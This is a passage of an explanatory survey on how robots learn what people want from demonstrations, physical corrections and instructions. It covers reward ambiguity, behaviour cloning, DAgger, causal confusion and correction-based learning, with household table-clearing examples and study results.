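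Both results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the habit one. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

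The assumption of noisy rationality rules out the possibility that a family secretly wants its jigsaw destroyed, but this assumption is sometimes false. People make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model that assumes noisy rationality treats repetition as evidence of a preference. If a father forgets to put the milk away ten evenings in a row, the robot will conclude that he wants it left out.

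A good fit to the data would not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability will fit the noisy model under some reward, which need not be the person's own. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes constantly, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that a robot can't learn these assumptions from observation alone.

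### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when ambiguity about the reward is harmless. The ambiguity is harmless for a robot's intended use if all the rewards that a source of data can't distinguish lead to the same result in that use.

Demonstrations pass this test if the robot will compute the best policy and carry it out in the environment where it learned. The plates go to the kitchen whether or not people enjoy holding them. This agrees with an earlier paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), whose algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert even though it may never recover the expert's reward. Most other sources of data pass too. Error-free comparisons between attempts are an exception,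 because they show which attempt is better but not by how much, and a robot needs to know how much when deciding whether to take a risk.

A reward learned from demonstrations can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can push a plate along the table instead of carrying it. One pushed plate in ten falls off a wooden table, and half fall off a polished one. The table below compares the person's true reward for a push with another the robot might learn.

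| Reward | Plate stops safely | Plate falls | Average on the wooden table | Average on the polished table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Learned | −1 | 8 | −0.1 | 3.5 |

On the wooden table the two rewards give pushing the same average value, so no demonstration there can distinguish them. On the polished table the learned reward favours pushing, because it gives points for broken plates. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever actions have different effects in the new environment than in the old one. For any average values chosen for those actions, some reward assigns those values and still fits the old demonstrations perfectly. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on what an action leads to, as in this example.

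The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't make failure likely. Real learning algorithms are built to favor some rewards over others, and few would learn one that favors breaking crockery, but smaller errors do occur. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) used a standard method to learn a reward for a simulated agent that had to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The reward worked on the original map. When they removed one charging tile, the same reward was highest along a path through the lava.

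### Showing the task in different places

The robot could rule out the mistaken reward for pushing if someone also demonstrated on the polished table. Let x be the reward when the plate stops safely and y the reward when it falls. If the demonstrations reveal the average value of pushing on each table, then

0.9x + 0.1y = −0.1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −4.5,

and the only solution is x = 1 and y = −10.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that demonstrations from a noisily rational demonstrator in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. Full identification may not be necessary, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a varied enough set of environments guarantees transfer to new ones even if part of the reward remains unknown.

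Demonstrating a task in varied settings is the most convincing reply to the ambiguity results. In practice, a robot can learn more from ten demonstrations at ten different tables than from a hundred at one. But somebody has to provide those demonstrations, and they don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a person's mistakes from their preferences. A father who forgets the milk at home will probably forget it in a holiday flat too, and the robot could still conclude that he doesn't want it on the table.

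### Teachers who choose their examples

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose demonstrations that make the objective obvious. To show that only empty glasses should be cleared, a parent might hold an empty glass to the light before carrying it off, and deliberately leave a half-full one behind. A robot designed to interpret such actions as teaching can learn more from each demonstration, including from what the teacher didn't do.

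Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if that expectation is wrong. In their example, a robot trying to work out whether it may walk on the grass sees a person take the pavement. A *literal* person, who just wants to get to the other side, takes either route equally often if the grass is allowed and always takes the pavement if it isn't. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach, always walks on the grass if it is allowed.

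Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes a literal person raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. A robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain of it. If the grass is allowed and a literal person took the pavement by chance, the second robot is certain of something false, while the first gives it a probability of only about 0.67.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. A literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal person:

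- Replacing the literal person with a teacher can't make things worse, because the teacher chooses demonstrations to help the literal robot.
- Replacing the literal robot with a pedagogic one can't make things better, because the literal robot already makes the best possible use of a literal person's behaviour.

They then tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each participant moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. The robots had to guess which of the eight was correct.

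As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when people *were* trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people teach differently. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. But in simulations with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%. That doesn't fully explain the result, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

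Milli and Dragan show that a model of people can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about the objective. This can happen when the model gets better at predicting actions that already make the objective clear, but worse at predicting ambiguous ones. Their experiment still supports teaching, since inferences were most accurate when people were trying to teach a literal robot. The family should choose helpful examples, but the robot shouldn't infer much from the examples they leave out.

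### Being wrong about the options

A robot can misjudge what else a person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like paying more for fewer peanuts.

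Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch between the options a person really had and those the robot assumed they had. The median loss was zero for every kind, since the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. The mean loss was 2.06 when the best option wasn't available to the person and the robot also overlooked some of the options that were, compared with 0.23 or less for each of the other kinds.

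In the worst case, the person's choice is worse than every alternative the robot considers, and the robot infers the opposite of the truth. For example, a child might put a wet glass on a wooden shelf because the draining board is too high and the only other place within reach is the floor. If the robot assumes the child could have reached the draining board and doesn't consider the floor, it will learn that wet glasses belong on wood.

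Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, which makes the worst case less likely. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't prevent the peanut mistake, where the robot assumed the person had more options than they did.

### A robot that learned to set the table

In a well-known example from MIT, *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), a robot arm learned from demonstrations to set a dinner table. It inferred formulas in temporal logic, such as "the small plate is eventually in place, and not before the large plate", rather than a numerical reward. The paper's innovation was to plan with many possible formulas at once instead of committing to one.

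*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) uses data from 71 recordings of people setting a table with up to eight items: three pieces of cutlery, two plates, a bowl, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked each item. The choice of items varied, but each item always went in the same place. The plates and bowl were stacked, so the large plate had to go down before the small one, and the small plate before the bowl.

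For the planning experiment, Shah and colleagues used the beliefs inferred from 30 of the demonstrations because these were the most uncertain. These beliefs covered 25 formulas, and the correct one was only the fourth most likely.

The robot then needed a rule for scoring its attempts against 25 formulas. The main method, called *minimum regret*, adds the probability of every formula an attempt satisfies and subtracts the probability of every formula it breaks. Shah and colleagues compared this with using only the most likely formulas, enough to reach a total probability of at least 90% or 70%, and with using only the single most likely formula. They ran each version 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on the real arm.

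| Formulas the robot used | Violations in simulation | Different placing orders in simulation | Violations on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25, by minimum regret | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |
| The likeliest 4 (at least 90%) | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| The likeliest 3 (at least 70%) | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| The single likeliest | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |

MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* (2020) gave the often-repeated figure of six mistakes in 20,000 simulated runs, whereas the paper lists three for minimum regret. Either way, the robot made far fewer mistakes when it considered several possible formulas than when it relied on the most likely one. That formula lacked one of the correct ordering rules, so the robot that relied on it broke that rule about half the time. The cautious robot gave up some variety for its reliability, using fewer of the 6,720 acceptable orders. When a fork was hidden,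 it set everything else and added the fork when it appeared.

Several conditions made this possible. People had already defined the eight facts that mattered, namely whether each item was in its place, so the robot didn't have to discover what to pay attention to. Engineers had programmed the movements, and the robot only chose which item to place next. The correct formula also fitted a template the researchers had supplied.

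The most important condition is that the robot could satisfy the formulas together. A robot that isn't sure whether the fork has to go down before the spoon can put it down first and be right either way. With the half-full glass, no action satisfies every objective. If the owner has gone to bed and the robot still has its beliefs from the first evening in the earlier example, taking the glass satisfies objectives with a total probability of 0.53, and leaving it satisfies the one with 0.47. Under minimum regret, the robot would take the glass, but that decision is little better than a coin toss.

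Demonstrations also tend to make the robot too strict. Each condition added to a formula doubles the weight the method gives it, provided the demonstrations satisfy all the conditions. If everyone happens to put the fork down before the mug, the robot may therefore learn a rule that nobody intended. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) addressed this by having the robot carry out an attempt it was unsure about and ask the teacher whether it was acceptable. In a study with users teaching the robot to set a table, its beliefs reached an average similarity of 0.86 to the correct specification, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain in accuracy required more of the teacher's time.

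### From examples to intentions

The objects the table-setting robot would encounter were specified in advance, which isn't possible for a robot in a home. Someone who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook for an art class would expect a robot to pack modelling clay next time. But a reward learned from the first bag may cover only the items in it.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to fill this gap. Their method has three steps:

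1. The robot learns a reward from demonstrations by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, assuming noisy rationality.
2. GPT-4o compares descriptions of the demonstrations with descriptions of ordinary robot behaviour in the same scenes, such as taking the shortest path. It then writes down the intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
3. When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether it is relevant to that intention. If so, the robot treats it as the matching object from training, so that clay counts as a paintbrush. If not, the robot treats it as a distraction.

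The reward itself never changes, and nobody has to provide new demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured how often the reward correctly identified which of two trajectories a person with the given intention would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without first working out an intention. Methods based on surface similarity confused a paintbrush with a toothbrush or a broomstick.

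The researchers also tried two of the tasks with a real arm. GIFT's scores favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the intention required. This tested whether the robot would choose the right object from a few candidates. The researchers also wrote the intentions behind the simulated preferences, so the experiments don't show how well GIFT recovers wishes that people haven't put into words.

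The demonstrations contained no clay, so the idea that clay is like a paintbrush came from the language model, which had learned from human writing how people group things. In effect, GIFT gets from text some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a robot can't get from behaviour. This is an advance on inferring everything from a few demonstrations, and it needs very little extra human work.

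Several intentions can still fit the same demonstration. If someone clears the plates and leaves the jigsaw, the language model might write "leave unfinished activities alone", and the robot would correctly leave a half-played game of chess. If the model wrote "leave toys alone" instead, the robot would wrongly clear away a half-written letter. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may choose the wrong level of generality, and that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or hold back when it is unsure. They propose having the robot ask the user more questions.

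## Copying behaviour and learning from corrections

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without working out an objective. In *behaviour cloning*, every moment of a demonstration becomes a training example that pairs what the robot sensed with what the demonstrator did next. Training adjusts a neural network to predict the demonstrator's actions. The method needs no reward function and no trial and error, and most vision-language-action models learn from robot data this way.

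Copying avoids the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, because the robot doesn't have to infer why someone left the jigsaw alone. But demonstrations mostly cover the situations that competent people get into. A robot that makes a mistake may reach a situation no demonstration covers, such as holding a slipping plate by its rim, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong too.

### How small errors compound

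Suppose a task takes T = 200 steps, and a policy chooses the wrong action once in every thousand steps (ε = 0.001) in situations like those in the demonstrations. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the robot would lose an average of ε × T = 0.2 steps per attempt. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and loses every later step too.

| What a mistake costs | Average loss, 200-step task | Average loss, 400-step task |
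|---|---|---|
| One step (ε × T) | 0.2 steps | 0.4 steps |
| That step and all later ones | 19 steps | 71 steps |
| Theoretical upper limit (ε × T²) | 40 steps | 160 steps |

In the middle row, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. A longer task gives the robot more chances to make its first mistake and more steps that can go wrong afterwards. As Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur in a task with only three states.

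### DAgger and the return of the supervisor

The obvious remedy is to teach the robot what to do after its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell gave this idea its standard form, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy by behaviour cloning.
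2. The robot attempts the task. At each step it follows either the expert or its own policy, usually relying less on the expert in later rounds.
3. The expert labels every situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes each round as training the policy to succeed on every trajectory collected so far, including the ones that went wrong. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The expert was a human in a racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros.

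DAgger's loss grows with μ × ε × T, where μ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake takes two steps to correct, the robot in the example loses about 0.4 steps instead of 19. But μ can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible. If the robot drops a glass, the expert can't undo the mistake, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

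The method also needs far more of the expert's time. At 30 camera frames a second, a 17-second attempt contains about 500 situations, and the expert would have to supply an arm movement for each one. Few people could do that accurately without steering the arm themselves. In human-gated versions such as HG-DAgger, a person therefore watches the robot and takes control only when it seems necessary, and the robot learns from what the person does while in control. The expert has to supply far fewer movements, but someone still has to watch every attempt.

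### A challenge to the quadratic picture

Foster and colleagues argue that the usual analysis makes copying look worse than it is. They study a version of behaviour cloning that many systems already use, in which training penalises the network heavily for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

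expected loss ≤ 8 × R × log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the network could represent, and R is the highest score possible in one attempt. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear directly in the formula, but if every step can earn a point, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T, not its square.

The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. Until its first wrong action, the robot does what the demonstrator would have done. The chance that it goes wrong somewhere in its own attempt therefore equals the chance that it would mispredict some action in a new demonstration. If that chance is 10%, the robot loses at most 10% of the score on average, which is 20 steps in a 200-step task and 40 in a 400-step task. The older bound still holds, but the same 10% chance corresponds to an error rate per step about half as large in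 the 400-step task.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the copier's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. They also proved that no method, including DAgger, can improve on this result in general under the same conditions.

Those conditions are demanding. The same network must choose the action at every step and be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and the demonstrator must be consistent. If the demonstrator's actions vary, as people's do, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of T, even with an expert on call. Foster and colleagues accept that copying is probably unstable in practice and that live experts probably help, and conclude that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

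The condition about representing the demonstrator's policy is especially likely to fail in a dining room. A mother may leave the half-full glass because she heard her son say he wanted the rest. If the robot learns only from camera images, no network can represent her policy, however many demonstrations she gives. The network will instead learn to rely on something in the images that happens to predict what she did.

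### Copying what was incidental

In the recorded demonstrations, a person starts clearing the table because everyone has finished eating, and the chairs are always empty by then. A policy that starts clearing whenever the chairs are empty will match every demonstration, but it will also take away a half-eaten dinner when the family leaves the table briefly.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem with copying. The network learns whatever predicts the demonstrator's actions, whether or not it caused them. More recordings of the same kind don't help if the cause and the coincidence always occur together. A good test score on recorded data doesn't reveal the problem either. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) that causally confused policies predict demonstrations accurately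 but perform poorly when they control the robot.

A well-known case is the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that can see its recent history learns to repeat its last action. People usually continue what they were doing a fraction of a second earlier, so repeating the last action predicts their behaviour very well. Similarly, a driving policy that knows the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent examples in robot arms, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. At least one earlier paper attributed such failures to the way a policy's own actions change the situations it encounters, rather than to causal confusion. The 2026 paper concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either explanation, because each case has needed its own fix or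 an expert on call.

The fixes generally add information that the demonstrations lack. The 2019 method trains a policy that can rely on different combinations of possible causes, then tests the combinations in the environment to see which works. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting conditions to find features that don't influence the expert, and hide those from the network. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look and trains the network to attend to the same places. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no further data, but only because its designers already knew which feature was misleading. For the family's robot, designers would need to know in advance that the empty chairs don't matter.

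### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how well a robot learns a task by copying different numbers of demonstrations. One person steered a low-cost arm through 225 demonstrations of a single task, putting a green ball in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts on the real arm. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models already trained on other robot data. Each percentage below comes from 20 to 50 attempts.

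| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Earlier training gave π0.5 a large advantage over ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but no measurable advantage with 100 or 200. Each demonstration takes about 17 seconds, so 100 take about 28 minutes of steering, plus the time to reset the scene.

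The last two rows show a policy copying something incidental. Each recording began with a pause, typically of about three seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay in the starting position, and the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the same recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. ACT and π0.5 always started despite learning from the uncut recordings, so the effect depends on the learning method as well as the data. However, ACT's typical delay before moving rose from 0.6 seconds after 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds after 200. The delay may have grown because ACT reproduced more of the pause as it saw more examples.

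The robots picked up the wrong ball in only 18 of the 1,340 attempts, although ACT and Diffusion Policy received no verbal instruction. In most failures, the robot did not start, missed the ball or lost its grip on it. Copying therefore specified the task well, but the task was easy to specify because the right ball was green in every demonstration.

The study covers only one task, one arm and one operator, and the room was dimmer during testing than during recording. Cowling also kept the length of training fixed, so policies trained on more examples saw each one less often. That may explain why some results fell past 50 demonstrations. Training choices can also matter more than data. When Cowling updated only 0.07% of π0.5's weights, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

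### One pull, four interpretations

Suppose a robot is carrying a plate towards the kitchen along a path that passes just above the jigsaw. A person takes hold of the arm, pulls it 20 centimetres to the left and lets go. The robot records the path it had planned, the moment of the pull and the new path. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to interpret such a record.

| What the pull is taken to be | What the robot learns | What may happen if the jigsaw moves |
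|---|---|---|
| The right action | Move left at this point | The robot still moves left, now into the jigsaw |
| Evidence about the objective | Passing close to the jigsaw is bad | It avoids the jigsaw, if it linked the pull to the right feature |
| A preference | The new path is better than the planned one | It depends on the features the robot uses to compare paths |
| A constraint | Stay close to what people would do, wherever they correct consistently | It applies the limits its model predicts for the new scene |

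HG-DAgger adds the person's pull on the arm to the training data as a short demonstration for the robot to copy. The new examples pair a view of the table with a movement to the left, but they don't record that the jigsaw was the reason for it. The robot may also copy any fumbling as the person took hold of the arm.

**Updating the objective.** Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the pull as evidence of what the person values. The robot describes each path by a few features, such as its length, and gives each feature a weight. It estimates the corrected path by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. Then it updates the weights:

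new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path),

where α sets how much the robot learns from one correction. The rule approximates the Bayesian reasoning described earlier, but is simple enough to run while the arm is moving. The table below applies it to the pull, with invented numbers and α = 1.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
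|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the jigsaw | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Closeness to the table's edge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Length | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

The robot now avoids the jigsaw, as the person wanted. But it has also learned to favour the edge of the table and to penalise long routes less, because the pull changed those features too. Ngui, McBeth and Amato describe the same problem in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), with the example of a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. They report that Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this unintended learning in 2018 by updating only the feature that changed most. In the jigsaw example, the robot would then learn only to avoid the jigsaw.

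Ngui and colleagues suggest correcting the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same movement in virtual reality while the person moves the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving an object solves the problem, the robot's path can't explain the improvement, because it hasn't changed. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid. None of four learning models identified the laptop as the reason from corrections that moved the arm, but one learned something close to the intended rule from corrections that moved the laptop. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would find the method natural.

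A person who corrects a robot by pulling its arm 20 centimetres away may have been happy with 10, so it is safer to conclude only that the corrected path is better than the planned one. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn corrections into comparisons of this kind and train a network to give a higher value to the better option in each pair. Their data are 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm placing shapes in holes.

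Wang and Fitzgerald tested two ways of using the corrected path. The first made a single comparison between the whole corrected path and the rest of the planned one. The second compared the two paths at 30 matching points and was much better at inferring where the person wanted the shape to go, with an error score of 0.07 against 0.70 for the single comparison.

They also used the robot's behaviour before each correction, assuming that the person thought it was getting steadily worse. At the table, this would mean each moment on the way to the jigsaw was worse than the one before. These comparisons were better for predicting when someone would step in. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen. But Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so it isn't yet clear whether they would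 improve its behaviour.

**Setting limits.** Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, treat corrections as a constraint on what the robot may learn from practice. A model predicts how a person would correct each proposed action, and how much people's corrections vary in each dimension of movement. The robot can then look for better actions as long as

the average over all dimensions of ((robot's action − predicted correction) ÷ spread of corrections)²

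stays below a fixed limit.

Suppose people pull the arm about 20 centimetres sideways, with a spread of 2 centimetres, but the height varies more, with a spread of 6 centimetres. If the robot's sideways position differs from the predicted correction by 4 centimetres, that difference contributes (4 ÷ 2)² = 4 to the average. The same difference in height contributes only (4 ÷ 6)² = 0.44. The robot therefore keeps its distance from the jigsaw but can vary its height more freely. It can't learn this from a single pull, because one pull doesn't show how much corrections vary.

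Zhao and colleagues found that the spread of real corrections varied about threefold between the joints of an arm. They tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated task, starting with about 20 recordings of corrections for each. Average success rose from 38.8% to 91.2%, although on two of the tasks they scored only the most delicate phase. The largest improvement was in hanging up a bag of snacks, from zero to 85%. A version that learned directly from the raw corrections was among the weakest on that task.

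But people can be consistent for reasons unrelated to the task. If everyone in the family is right-handed and finds it easier to pull the arm to the left, the robot will treat that direction as important.

### How good corrections are

All four interpretations assume that a correction contains useful information, but they differ in how good the correction has to be. Copying assumes the correction is a good action in its own right. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people who had experience of steering robots. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, and could take control at any time. The researchers then judged the actions by how quickly each would lead to success, as estimated by a separately trained policy.

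By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Finishing the task after a typical corrective action took 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In about 30% of the periods of human control, the robot ended further from success than it started.

These figures don't necessarily mean people are bad at the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that the people and the trained policy both succeeded most of the time, and suggest that they often used different methods, such as grasping an object from the other side. The measure also counts only the time to success, so pulling the arm around a jigsaw counts as a poor correction because the direct route is faster. The study is good evidence that corrections are an unreliable guide to efficient movement,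 but we can learn little from it about how well they convey unstated wishes.

Experiments on real robots also count against copying corrections directly. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, started with policies that handled most of a task but often failed at the precise final step. A person corrected the robot during eight to ten attempts at each of three tasks. One version of the robot learned to reproduce those corrections. Another, called ARC, used them only to decide when to adjust its movement and in which directions, then learned the adjustment itself from practice with a reward. Each version had 12 trials per task.

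| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total successes out of 36 | 12 | 11 | 27 |

Copying helped the robot slightly on two tasks but made it much worse at stacking trays, so overall the robot gained nothing from the corrections. ARC did far better, though the comparison isn't entirely even because ARC had two rounds of practice that the copying version lacked. With only 12 trials in each cell, the small differences could be due to chance.

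*ROVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Policies that copied people's interventions often moved hesitantly, and they did worse than policies trained only on demonstrations at both wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. The operators controlled the robot through motion capture of their own bodies. When they took over, they first had to adjust to the robot's awkward position, and the robot learned to copy those adjustments too. A person who takes hold of a single arm has less to adjust to, so the problem may be milder at the dinner table.

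### When people step in

The moment a person chooses to intervene also carries information. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants usually intervened after the robot's progress had stalled over the preceding steps, not in response to a single bad action. The robot's latest action was about as good just before an intervention as at other times. A rule based on stalled progress predicted interventions better than one based on bad actions, but it was still weak. It caught 61% of the moments when people took control, and only 18% of its predictions were correct.

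The participants' task may partly explain this finding, because they were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. A family member would also stop a robot that was making good progress towards the kitchen but heading over the jigsaw.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the full data from the 120-person study, including 3,585 corrections, to test whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer the person's goal. Timing helped at the start of a correction, when the robot had only the place where the person had grasped it and the direction of their pull to go on. It didn't help at the end, because people usually let go close to the goal, so the final position already revealed it. The benefit at the start also disappeared once the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's movement.

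People often waited a long time before correcting the robot. Corrections early in the movement were so rare that Wang and colleagues didn't analyse them separately. If a family behaves similarly, the robot shouldn't treat a lack of intervention as approval, because it may already have swept a few jigsaw pieces onto the floor by the time someone pulls its arm away.

A robot that works alone has to recognise when a person would have stepped in. Singh and colleagues showed that it needs to learn this from what happened just before each correction. A detector trained on moments during corrections never activated in 10 unaided attempts, probably because the person had already moved the robot in all its training examples. A detector trained on the five moments before each correction activated in all 10.

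### Corrections the robot can't represent

The update rule can only change the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose the robot in the earlier example tracks its closeness to the table's edge and the length of its path, but has no feature for jigsaws. After the same pull, it still raises the weight on the edge from 0 to 0.4 and changes the weight on length from −1 to −0.8. The robot learns to carry plates along the table's edge, where they are more likely to fall, but it learns nothing about the jigsaw.

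Wang and colleagues describe a safeguard by Bobu and colleagues, in which the robot first checks how well its existing features can explain a correction. For example, if the person had wanted the arm near the edge, they would probably have pulled it straight there. When none of the robot's possible objectives explains the actual pull well, the robot gives the correction little weight, which in the noisily rational model means assuming a low β for it. This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn to avoid the jigsaw, so someone will have to pull the arm away again the next evening.

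A person can also teach the robot a new feature. Ngui and colleagues describe a method called FERL, in which someone moves the arm several times from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A network then learns a quantity that falls along each path. This takes more effort than one correction, but the robot can use the feature in later tasks.

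Ngui and colleagues note that a person can't express "keep the cup away from the laptop" by moving the robot's arm, because the wish concerns two objects and not the robot. Moving the arm also can't show that the half-full glass should stay until its owner has finished with it, although a person could explain that in one sentence.

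## Instructions and single demonstrations given to pretrained robots

A person can say "Leave that glass until Tom has finished his drink" in about three seconds, and the instruction includes a condition that nobody could express by pulling on the robot's arm. But it only helps a robot that already knows a lot about glasses, drinks and people. Robots now get much of that knowledge from *pretraining*, the long training on text, images, video and recorded movement before anyone teaches them a particular task. Some pretrained robots can also attempt a new task immediately after watching it once.

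### How an instruction becomes movement

Many vision-language-action models have two parts. *Helix* describes an early system of this kind from the humanoid robot company Figure. A slower network takes in the words and the camera images and produces a set of numbers representing what the request means in that scene. A faster network turns those numbers into movements 200 times a second, so the robot can adjust its grip on a plate without interpreting the request again.

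The model learned by copying captioned recordings, and neither network contains a definition of "clear". When a family says "clear the table", the model does something like what people did in similar scenes with similar captions. Its earlier training on web text and images helps with unfamiliar wording, so "take the crockery away" can lead to the same behaviour even if no recording had that caption.

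How well a robot follows instructions depends heavily on its model's design. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) compares a revised robot model with its predecessor. Success at following instructions rose from 52.8% to 93.2% on a simulated block-pushing benchmark, but only from 36.4% to 54.4% on simulated humanoid tasks.

Pretraining on words and pictures also teaches a robot more about meaning than about movement. "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves," the Harvard computer scientist Du says in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*. A model may connect "napkin" with the right object without having learned how cloth folds. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that vision-language-action models generalize well to new meanings but poorly to new movements. It proposes instead a *world action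 model*, which learns to predict upcoming video frames together with the robot's actions. In tests on real robots, this more than doubled performance on new tasks and in new environments.

### What general knowledge can settle

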